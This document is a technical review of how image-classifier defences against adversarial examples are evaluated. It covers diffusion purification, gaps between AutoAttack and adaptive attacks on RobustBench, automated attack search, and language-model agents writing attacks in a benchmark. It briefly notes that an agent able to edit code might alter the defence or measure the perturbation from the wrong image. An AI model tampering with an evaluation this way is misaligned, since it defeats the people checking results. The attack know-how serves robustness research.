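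Kassis and colleagues also dispute the usual explanation of why purification should work. An attacker can use gradients through the denoising network to make it produce images that the classifier mislabels. The attacker's perturbation doesn't have to survive purification, because the denoising network can create the misleading features itself.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the defence's random draws in advance, which a normal white-box attacker doesn't have. It concluded that these defences resist attacks mainly because their randomness hides the effective attack directions, and that they have little ability to remove the perturbation.

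### One purification or many?

Most evaluations purify the final attacked image once and record whether the classifier gets it right. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that this understates the risk, because a real attacker can submit the same image again. They count an attack as successful if the classifier is wrong after any of several purifications, typically ten. Kassis and colleagues propose that the defence instead purify several copies of the image and take a majority vote of the classifier's predictions.

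These rules can give very different results for the same image. The table shows the chance that the defence holds, assuming each purification fails independently with the probability in the first column.

| Chance that one purification fails | One purification | All ten correct | Majority of eleven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 92% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

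Kassis and colleagues report robust accuracy below 17.19% when they combine corrected gradients with repeated purification. That figure isn't comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84%, because part of the drop comes from the stricter rule. The rule would also lower accuracy on clean images if the purifier sometimes spoils them. It suits services that let people retry without limit, such as a spam filter. Reporting both figures seems best for comparing defences.

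The two groups disagree about how to attack. Wang and colleagues argue that EOT works badly on purification because different random purifications can require conflicting changes, and the average of those changes works poorly against all of them. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues found that this and other specialised additions made attacks weaker than plain backpropagation with accurate gradients. They also found an error in the gradient code of *DiffHammer*, which may account for part of its case against EOT.

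Majority voting gave purification some real protection against attacks with a fixed ε. Kassis and colleagues then broke this defence with low-frequency changes, which alter neighbouring pixels together, and report accuracy near 0%. A denoiser has more trouble removing these changes because they look more like natural variation in an image. The attack limits changes by a measure of perceptual similarity and sets no ℓ∞ bound, so the result matters for deployment but is not a robust accuracy at 8/255.

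### A purifier tested against the newer attack

*TARO* (2026) proposes a diffusion purifier that also optimises the image, and tests it against this low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10. The attack reduced the accuracy of two older forms of purification, including a version of DiffPure, to 0.0%, while TARO kept substantially more of its accuracy. TARO also resisted low-frequency images made to attack the DiffPure version.

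The attack is a good choice, since many developers still test new purifiers only with older attacks. But the second check is weak evidence, because those images were made without accounting for TARO's optimisation. The direct attack averaged 20 draws per step, far fewer than the 128 that Kassis and colleagues could use. TARO's lead could therefore shrink or vanish under a stronger attack. An evaluator could start by raising the number of draws, checking that the gradient runs through every step of the optimisation, and testing the attack on planted adversarial examples.

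## When do adaptive attacks beat AutoAttack, and by how much?

On ordinary networks with some form of adversarial training, stronger attacks have rarely brought robust accuracy more than a tenth of a percentage point below AutoAttack's figure. The large differences, from about 2 points to more than 50, mostly come from defences that change how the model computes its answer. Much of the evidence is on RobustBench, which lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest that any attack has produced.

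### The "best known" column

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ε = 8/255 had 99 entries. For 16 of them, the best-known figure was below AutoAttack's.

| Entries | Number | AutoAttack minus best known |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks, multi-targeted attack | 11 | 0.01 to 0.13 points |
| MixedNUTS | 1 | 0.37 points |
| MeanSparse | 2 | 2.18 and 3.14 points |
| Neural-ODE defence | 1 | 7.08 points |
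| k-winners-take-all | 1 | 11.10 points |

The median gap among the first eleven is 0.04 percentage points, or four of the 10,000 test images. Gaps this small are unsurprising because APGD-T already targets all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, so a multi-targeted attack mostly repeats that search with different settings.

The other five entries all add to the network or change how it chooses a label. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of two networks, one accurate on clean images and one robust, through a nonlinear function that needs no further training. Its accuracy on clean images is 95.19%, higher than that of any other model near the top of the leaderboard except a similar mixture. Its developers ran an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which lowered robust accuracy from 70.08% to 69.71%. The similar mixture, from a paper on adaptive smoothing, has the same robust accuracy in both columns.

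The gaps can change the ranking. By AutoAttack's figures alone, the neural-ODE defence would be fifth, but it is sixteenth by the best-known figures.

RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table has the same pattern on a smaller scale. Four of its 38 entries have a gap: 2.53 points for MeanSparse, 0.11 for MixedNUTS, and 0.01 and 0.06 for two adversarially trained networks.

For most entries, equal figures in the two columns mean only that nobody has submitted a better attack. All eleven networks in the first row come from three papers, and their developers ran the multi-targeted attack alongside AutoAttack. The same attack might well find a few more errors on other networks. The best-known figure can also be too high. The 7.40% for k-winners-take-all may be an example, because a tailored attack reduced the robust accuracy of a different network with this defence to 0.16%.

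Selection also works in the other direction. People are more likely to spend time attacking a model that looks suspicious, so five large gaps among the unusual entries don't show how often an unusual defence will have one. The entry rules also exclude most randomised defences and those that optimise at test time, where AutoAttack is least reliable, so the leaderboard can't show how large the gap gets on them.

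### The neural-ODE defence

The defence by Kang, Song and colleagues, in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, adds a block near the end of an already trained network. The block treats the network's features z as the starting point of a differential equation and lets them move for a fixed time:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z)$$

Training adjusts h so that the features of each class lie near a stable equilibrium, a point to which nearby values return. The block is meant to undo small disturbances.

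A simple equation with a single feature shows both the appeal and the weakness:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=z-z^3$$

The equation has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, which could stand for two classes. If an attack moves a feature from 0.9 to 0.7, the equation pulls it back towards 1. But if the attack moves it from 0.1 to −0.1, the equation pulls it towards −1 and makes the error worse. The block can't repair an image whose features crossed to the wrong side of 0 before reaching the block.

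The same pull makes the gradient hard to use, because different starting points end up almost together near an equilibrium and the output hardly changes with the input. The equation solver may add to the problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, studied a related defence and found that solvers which adjust their own step size mask gradients. PGD failed on these networks, but Carlini and Wagner's attack and the gradient-free SPSA succeeded.

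Kang and colleagues published results for each AutoAttack component on a TRADES network, with and without their block, at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | TRADES alone | With the neural-ODE block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, targeted | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB, targeted | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| All four | 53.69% | 57.76% |

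These figures already show warning signs. The block raised accuracy by 28.7 points under FAB and 14.8 under APGD with cross-entropy, but by only 3.1 under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Square Attack also became the strongest of the four. On the plain network, the four attacks together did almost no better than APGD-T alone. With the block, they lowered accuracy 4.45 points further than the best single attack did, so each attack was missing many images that another could break.

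The RobustBench entry uses a larger network, whose robust accuracy is 66.58% without the block and 71.28% under AutoAttack with it. Kang and colleagues also tested the defence on images that AutoAttack had generated against the original network, and measured a robust accuracy of 73.38%.

The defended network's result in that second test could not have fallen much below the original network's, because AutoAttack normally returns an image unaltered when it fails. Such images made up 66.58% of the test set, and the defended network would classify nearly all of them correctly.

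RobustBench lists a better version of the same idea, which ran APGD on the original network and tried the resulting images on the defended one. Robust accuracy fell to 64.20% when an image counted as broken if either these images or AutoAttack's own succeeded. This worked because the original network still has usable gradients and the block receives nearly the same features, since training had kept the original weights fixed apart from the final layer.

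The network is therefore about 2.4 points less robust with the block than without it. The earlier re-evaluation of test-time defences also found the TRADES version less robust than its base model.

### Better target classes: MALT

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, looked for errors that AutoAttack misses on ordinary robust networks. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, so on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they may miss an easier target with a lower logit.

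MALT ranks the candidates by how far away they seem to be. If c is the class the model predicts and j is a wrong class, it computes

$$\frac{z_c-z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_c-\nabla_x z_j\|}$$

and prefers the lowest values. As in FAB, this is the gap between the two logits divided by how fast a change to the image can close it. But AutoAttack's version of FAB still picks its nine targets by their logits.

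Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 10. One wrong class has a logit of 8, and its gap to the predicted class closes at a rate of 1, so its distance is 2. Another has a logit of 4, but its gap closes at a rate of 6, so its distance is 1. The second class is the better target despite its lower logit.

MALT computes this distance for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs APGD with the targeted DLR loss towards the nearest nine. On two ImageNet images where AutoAttack had failed, the target classes that led to successful attacks had the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Considering all 1,000 classes instead of 100 gave the same robust accuracy on the one network where Melamed and colleagues tried it.

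MALT's gains over AutoAttack were tiny. On four CIFAR-100 networks, robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack, a difference of at most seven images out of 10,000. On five ImageNet networks, it was 0.02 to 0.06 points lower, or one to three of the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. MALT also broke every image that AutoAttack broke.

MALT's main advantage is speed. An image that withstands the whole attack takes about 1,900 passes through the network with MALT, compared with 9,727 with AutoAttack. In practice, MALT was about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet.

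This is fairly good evidence that AutoAttack misses very few adversarial examples because of poor target choice on adversarially trained networks. It is weaker evidence that AutoAttack misses nothing else, because MALT uses the same APGD attack and could fail on the same images. MALT also has no gradient-free component, so it cannot replace AutoAttack on a defence that masks its gradients.

### AutoAttack and tailored attacks side by side

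The next table widens the comparison to defences that RobustBench would not accept. All results are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031. A negative difference means AutoAttack was stronger.

| What the defence does | Defence | AutoAttack | Tailored attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the loss | Max-Mahalanobis centres | 0.00% | Below 0.5% | About 0 |
| Changes the loss | Feature scattering | 36.65% | 42.16% | −5.5 |
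| Changes the loss | Adversarial interpolation | 36.46% | 45.07% | −8.6 |
| Blocks gradients | MeanSparse, top network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.2 |
| Blocks gradients | k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.1 |
| Adds randomness | ME-Net, standard training | 18.2% | 15% | 3 |
| Adds randomness | ME-Net, adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% | −6 |
| Adds randomness and blocks gradients | Ensemble everything everywhere | 61.8% | 10.9% | 50.9 |
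| Processes features at test time | Neural-ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.1 |
| Purifies the image at test time | DiffPure | 63.60% | 46.84% | 16.8 |

For Max-Mahalanobis and ME-Net, the AutoAttack figures come from Croce and Hein, and the tailored-attack figures come from Tramèr and colleagues. Ma and colleagues ran both attacks on feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, Lee and Kim ran both on DiffPure, and Zhang and colleagues ran both on "ensemble everything everywhere". The remaining figures are from RobustBench.

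Some of these comparisons are more direct than others. The two ME-Net evaluations may have used different networks, and Croce and Hein had adapted their attacks to randomness by averaging gradients. Lee and Kim gave AutoAttack the same shortened gradient computation as their PGD attack, so neither attack had exact gradients. AutoAttack later did much better against purification defenses when it used accurate gradients.

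AutoAttack beat the attack designed for imbalanced gradients on both defences listed, probably because AutoAttack combines large early steps with a separate run towards each wrong class. An attack built for a particular weakness isn't necessarily stronger than AutoAttack, so it makes sense to run both.

In a broader comparison, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues searched automatically for a good attack on each of 24 models. The attacks they found produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten models, and were about as strong as AutoAttack on the other fourteen.

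Yao and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack for that comparison by using its rand version on randomised models and adding BPDA for components without a useful derivative. Without BPDA, AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks would all have failed on models with such components. But the 24 models included many unusual defences, so ten out of 24 is not an estimate of the rate for defences in general.

### Defences that fell after passing AutoAttack

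"Ensemble everything everywhere" has the largest gap in the table. Its developers had reasons besides AutoAttack to think it was robust. When they started from a blank image and maximised the score for *cat*, the result looked somewhat like a cat. Robust networks often behave this way, so the gradients through the defence seemed useful. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the gradients produce such images, but found that the model had little robustness. ME-Net had already shown the same combination.

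Zhang and colleagues' plots of the loss around an image gave a better indication. The surface was full of sharp spikes, and it became much smoother when they fixed the defence's random choices. Plain PGD with 500 steps also gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack, although AutoAttack contains a stronger version of PGD. They think the extra steps helped PGD cope with the randomness.

The final figures combine attacks by two groups that began working separately. One used PGD and reduced robust accuracy to 11.3%. The other reached 13.8% with APGD, averaging 100 gradients at each step. To explore more widely, this attack first allowed changes of up to 3ε, then shrank them to ε. Using the stronger attack on each image gave 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack had given 47.9%.

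All these figures are for 100 images, with standard deviations of roughly 1 to 3 points over ten runs, far smaller than a gap of 50 points. The figures don't cover the larger, adversarially trained versions for which the developers had reported their best results, because those models weren't public.

Sabre, a defense published at a leading security conference in 2024, cleans up images before an adversarially trained network classifies them. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 29% to 11%, and that it was "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks". According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, the second claim meant only that AutoAttack had done no better than PGD, and nobody had designed an attack specifically for Sabre.

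The evaluation code had applied BPDA to the clean-up step and treated it as the identity on the backward pass, although the step had a usable gradient of its own. Removing BPDA took one line of code and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. The developers then released three more versions, each of which fell to another very small change:

| Version | What misled the attack | Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
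|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unnecessary BPDA | Remove it | 0% |
| Second | A rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels, with zero gradient | Ignore the rounding while attacking | 0% |
| Fourth | Unexplained: PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The second result is for a network trained with the developers' code, because they had not yet released their own CIFAR-10 model.

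Sabre is weaker evidence about AutoAttack's design than "ensemble everything everywhere" is, because any attack that uses gradients will fail if the evaluation code supplies the wrong ones. Square Attack, which is part of standard AutoAttack, uses no gradients and would have been unaffected. But according to the critique, the original evaluation included no gradient-free attack, so the developers may have run an incomplete AutoAttack or the rand version, which leaves out Square Attack.

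Sabre's published results showed clear signs of a flawed evaluation. Its reported accuracy was 92.66% at ε = 0.5, although an attacker can turn every image grey within that bound. On a speech dataset, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

### What predicts a large gap

The most useful predictor of the gap between AutoAttack and adaptive attacks is whether the defence changes the computation that produces the label. When a defence changes only the training, adaptive attacks have usually gained little over AutoAttack, even when the training made cross-entropy useless as an attack loss. There are exceptions, such as logit squeezing, which can leave an ordinary network with a very bumpy loss surface. Changing the computation does not always cause a large gap. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of two networks that both have usable gradients, and its gap is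 only 0.37 points.

The attacks that Tramèr and colleagues built for thirteen defences suggest why. They grouped the attacks by recurring themes, such as optimising the loss by a different method or finding and attacking the part of the defence that matters. They list only a better optimiser for the ensemble trained to disagree, and a better loss and optimiser for Max-Mahalanobis. AutoAttack supplies both without any knowledge of the defence, and it reduced both defences to 0% robust accuracy, at ε = 8/255 for Max-Mahalanobis and ε = 0.02 for the ensemble. It can't replace CrossMax with an average or choose to generate the images on the underlying network. It also has no loss for a separate detector that rejects images.

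Disagreement among AutoAttack's own components is another good sign of a large gap. RobustBench flags its neural-ODE and k-winners-take-all results, the two with the largest gaps, as potentially unreliable. It does not flag MixedNUTS or either MeanSparse network, so a gap of two or three points can occur without being flagged.

When a defense adds a component to a network that is already robust, it is useful to compare the claimed improvement with how much a better attack later lowers the measured robust accuracy.

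| Added component | Gain under AutoAttack | Gap found later |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, top CIFAR-10 network | 1.57 points | 2.18 points |
| MeanSparse, second CIFAR-10 network | 1.01 points | 3.14 points |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 2.11 points | 2.53 points |
| Neural-ODE block | 4.70 points | 7.08 points |

In all four cases, the whole gain disappeared under the better attack, and the network was slightly less robust than before the component was added. Three of the four cases involve the same component, so they don't establish a general rule. But the better attacks were simple, either BPDA with the identity function or APGD on the original network, and an evaluator could run both before crediting a new component with a gain of a few points.

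High robustness without adversarial training is even more suspect. Nearly all the best entries on RobustBench use some variant of adversarial training, a pattern Croce and colleagues already noted when they introduced the leaderboard. The version of "ensemble everything everywhere" that Zhang and colleagues attacked was not adversarially trained, and their attack removed more than four fifths of its measured robust accuracy.

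## Can the building of adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen attacks that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defence, because no single strategy would have broken every defence. Even the most common of their recurring themes applied to only seven of the thirteen.

| Theme | Defences | What an automatic system would have to do |
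|---|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, or something close to it | 7 | Find the components that block gradients, and remove or replace them |
| Target the parts that matter | 6 | Work out which components decide the answer |
| Change the goal to an easier one | 6 | Choose among losses, including targeted ones and ones that imitate another image |
| Use a consistent loss | 5 | Tell whether a higher loss really means a stronger attack |
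| Try other ways of optimising | 5 | Run several attacks with many settings |
| Use a strong attack in adversarial training | 3 | Retrain the defended network |

The last theme is mainly advice to developers, who often train their networks against attacks that are too weak. Tramèr and colleagues also kept every attack as simple as they could, because it is easier to see why a simple attack failed.

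A program can easily run several attacks with many settings. Determining which component of a defence matters, or whether a loss is consistent, is harder to automate because both depend on how the defence produces its output.

Automating adaptive attacks would mean writing a program that chooses a different attack for each defence. The thirteen defences show that no fixed attack is enough, but they don't rule out such a program. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, which makes automation seem more feasible. The tools were already well known, and the original evaluators had mostly chosen or combined them badly.

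### Searching over known building blocks

Yao and colleagues turned those known tools into a set of parts that a program can combine. Each attack in their search has three parts:

- **A change to the network.** The program can remove any component whose input and output have the same size. It can also keep the component and apply BPDA, using either the identity function or a small network trained to imitate the component.
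- **An attack algorithm.** There are eight, from FGSM to APGD and Square Attack, each with its own settings. The program can add random starts or average gradients over a defence's random choices.
- **A loss.** The options include cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, with or without a target class. The program can also try to match the logits of a clean image from another class.

The attack runs on the changed network, but an image counts as broken only if it also fools the original defence. The search then works as follows:

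1. Try each possible change to the network with the same test attack, APGD on cross-entropy, and keep the change that works best.
2. Try 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images. A statistical model of the results so far proposes each new combination.
3. Keep the best 16 combinations and test them on 200 images. Keep the best four of those, test them on 400 images, and choose the winner.
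4. Set aside the images that the winner breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

The third step accounts for most of the reduction in computation. One round needs 6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600 = 11,200 attacks on single images, while testing all 64 combinations on 10,000 images would need 640,000. With the usual settings, the search took between 40 minutes and 17 hours per model on one consumer graphics card.

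The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | ε | AutoAttack | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data (Carmon) | 8/255 | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Feature scattering | 8/255 | 36.74% | 37.11% |
| Input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| k-winners-take-all, standard training | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| Robust network with random rotation added | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% |
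| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% |

On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the search never lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.08 points, and all the attacks it found were variants of APGD. The gains came from defences that block gradients, make random choices or reject images.

The search also found BPDA substitutes that would otherwise take some thought to devise. For thermometer encoding, accuracy under APGD was 18.5% when BPDA used the identity function and 3.7% when it used a small network trained to imitate the encoding. Across all the models, the search chose cross-entropy less often than DLR or a margin loss, which is further evidence that cross-entropy is a poor default.

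The largest gains over AutoAttack depended partly on extra computing time. On the detector by Stutz and colleagues, the gap was 50.8 points after a search for eight attacks, but 38.1 points after a search for three. On an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all, the search gained only 1.35 points until Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per image, ten or more times the usual limit. Accuracy then fell to 17.70%, compared with 64.91% under AutoAttack. The final attack took 38 hours and AutoAttack took under three, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from adapting the attack and how much from running it longer.

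In three comparisons, Yao and colleagues checked whether the search could match a human attack that wasn't among its building blocks. This is a better test of the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

| Defence | Human attack | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 31.6% | 39.54% with three attacks, 26.87% with eight |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 0.16% | 2.31% |
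| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 0% | 3.07% |

For k-winners-take-all, the search excluded the kind of attack that had given the 0.16%. For the detector by Hu and colleagues, the search chose a fairly weak version of PGD, which helped because stronger attacks produced overconfident errors that the detector caught.

These results count against a strict reading of "cannot be automated". A figure of 2.31% or 3.07% is enough to show that the defence failed, even though a human-built attack did slightly better. But an error of two or three points matters when a developer claims a gain of about that size, as with MeanSparse.

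Yao and colleagues described their search space as "inherently incomplete" and expected experts to keep inventing new kinds of attack while the program did the trial and error. The program also uses less information than a full white-box attacker would have, because it has access only to the model's implementation and not to its training data or training method.

### Adapting only part of the attack

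*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses "adaptive" in a narrower sense. Its tool shares the abbreviation A³ with the one by Yao and colleagues but works differently. It always runs PGD on the margin loss, and changes only where the attack starts and how it divides its steps among the images from model to model.

Each run draws a random weight for each class, takes a few steps that push the logits in the direction of those weights, and then continues with ordinary PGD steps. After the first round, the tool favours directions similar to those that led to successful attacks. If most successes began by lowering the true class's logit, for example, most later runs will begin that way too. On some models, the useful starts raised the true class's logit, even though attacks are normally designed to lower it. Liu and colleagues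 suspect that masked gradients are the reason.

The tool also stops attacking difficult images. Before each new round, it ranks the images by loss and drops those with the lowest, and the share it drops eventually grows to 97%. This saves a lot of computation because the attack will never succeed on most images if the model is robust. The remaining images get more steps per round, rising from 25 to 50.

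Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 47 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On every model, it measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, but by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. It needed about a tenth as many forward passes through the network as AutoAttack and a fifth as many backward passes. It also won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams.

The starting direction made a large difference on some networks with distorted losses. For adversarial interpolation, with 150 steps per image, accuracy was 42.52% with random directions, 40.01% with the learned ones, and 55.47% with the learned ones reversed. So the tool learns something about each model, but it can't replace a component that blocks gradients or write a loss for a detector. Nearly all the models in the main comparison came from different training methods, and AutoAttack already handles such models well.

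*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) is a testing tool that adapts its choice of attacks to the model. Its library contains more than 50 attacks, including some for language models and audio. The tool first screens the model for gradient masking and estimates its robustness from how well the network separates the classes internally. It then uses a record of earlier results to select attacks under several norms, and changes the attacks' weights if it finds signs of masking. None of these steps involves writing a new loss or building an attack from the defence's code.

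The screening also looks unreliable. Its main signal of gradient masking is a large average loss gradient, but a defence that rounds its inputs has a gradient of zero and would not trigger this signal. The other two signals are a gap between white-box and black-box results and a gradient that changes under small noise. The combined check requires two of the three signals, and rounding would probably trigger only the gap.

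In a test on ten RobustBench models, the tool flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, 60.27% and 43.21%. Less robust models would be expected to have large gradients, so the flags are weak evidence of masking. Talluri reports a detection rate of 92%, but chose the threshold to reach that rate on 12 known cases. The threshold needs testing on cases that weren't used to set it.

### Agents that read the code

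Unlike these tools, a language-model agent can in principle read a defence's code, work out how the defence reaches its answer and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this task. Scoring can be automated because a program can check every attacked image, however the agent produced it.

The search for defences started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose defences. Manual review then selected 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours' work, usually because it relied on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, including several defences that Tramèr and colleagues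 had attacked.

They added 24 defences from a self-study course on evaluating robustness. These are published defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse, so comparing the two sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from the code itself.

The agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and the value of ε, and has to return 1,000 altered images. It can also receive the defence's paper, but this didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the robust accuracy of every defence. When they need a single score, they count a defence as broken if its robust accuracy is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

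By this measure, even a perfect agent could not score 100%, because the set includes TRADES and other forms of adversarial training that are robust to some extent. The benchmark's TRADES network has 85.4% clean accuracy, so an attack would have to bring its accuracy below 42.7% to succeed. AutoAttack left another TRADES network with robust accuracy more than 10 points above that threshold, and stronger attacks have barely lowered such figures. The measure also gives an attack the same credit for reducing a defence's accuracy to 44% as for reducing it to zero.

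The table combines results from the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper, from March 2025, with results from the conference version that July.

| Agent | Textbook versions broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did about equally well on the textbook versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences in their original code. An evaluator who tested agents only on the textbook versions would have missed most of that improvement.

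The first version of the paper also shows where the agents got stuck. The agent had to complete four stages in order, and these are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 research implementations:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Get a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a single gradient step work | 13 |
| Make a full iterative attack work | 11 |

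It failed on 20 defences before it started working out how to attack them. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, largely because they kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. No agent produced a working attack on the Max-Mahalanobis defence, although AutoAttack alone had reduced the robust accuracy of a network with that defence to 0%.

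Other failures had more to do with a lack of understanding. One agent replaced a component that had no gradient with a made-up gradient, the sum of the image's pixels. This is nonzero, so the attack runs, but it doesn't help the attack find the model's errors. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agents never found the right fix.

The agents did succeed on some defences that had taken experts real effort to break. The best attack on k-winners-take-all reduced accuracy to 2.0%, and the best on one version of Sabre reduced it to 3.1%. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or used poor settings, so these results don't count as definitive breaks of the originals. Each attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4, depending on the model. At that price, a developer could run an agent on every new defence, even if the agent usually fails.

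Published attacks exist for several of the defences, so an agent's training data might include them. This probably didn't inflate the early scores much, because giving an agent the published attack hardly helped. A more capable agent could make better use of the same information, so high scores from newer models would be more convincing on defences that nobody had yet broken.

Language models have become much better at programming since July 2025, so current agents would probably break considerably more than 37% of the research code. *Claudini* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, supports this estimate. It reports that coding agents devised new algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and it proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating defences. The result also weakens the 2021 view that inventing new attacks has to be left to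 people, although nobody has shown that it carries over to image classifiers.

### What automatic search can miss, and how to check it

If an automatic tool reports a success, a person can check it without understanding the attack, using only the original images, the altered ones and an untouched copy of the defence. As with "ensemble everything everywhere", the check should run in a separate program, because an agent that can edit code may change the defence or measure ε from the wrong image. If the defence makes random choices, the evaluator should also classify the saved images again with new random choices, because a search that keeps the best of 64 trials may have kept one that succeeded by chance.

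Failures are much harder to judge. The tool by Yao and colleagues can only combine the parts it has, and some attacks designed by people used parts it lacks. CrossMax, for example, turns several lists of class scores into one. Its input and output differ in size, so the tool couldn't have removed it, and replacing it with a plain average wasn't among the options. The tool can also miss an attack because of the order in which it searches. It chooses its change to the network by running APGD on cross-entropy, and only then tries other losses. If a defence both blocks gradients and makes cross-entropy useless, the right change may look no better than the wrong ones, and the tool may discard it before trying a better loss.

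An evaluator who uses an agent should first read the agent's log. If a defence still has 85% accuracy because the agent couldn't install an old library, the defence has not been tested. If the attack did run, the evaluator can plant adversarial examples in the defended network and check whether the attack finds them.

It also helps to run the same tool on a similar defence that people have already broken, after removing the known attack from its library, as Yao and colleagues did. If the tool leaves 30% accuracy on the broken defence where a human attack left none, then 30% on the new defence is very weak evidence of robustness.

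The evaluator should still write one simple attack by hand, starting from the decision rule. If this attack succeeds on images where the automatic search failed, the evaluator can add its loss, or any substitute component it uses, to the search and rerun it.
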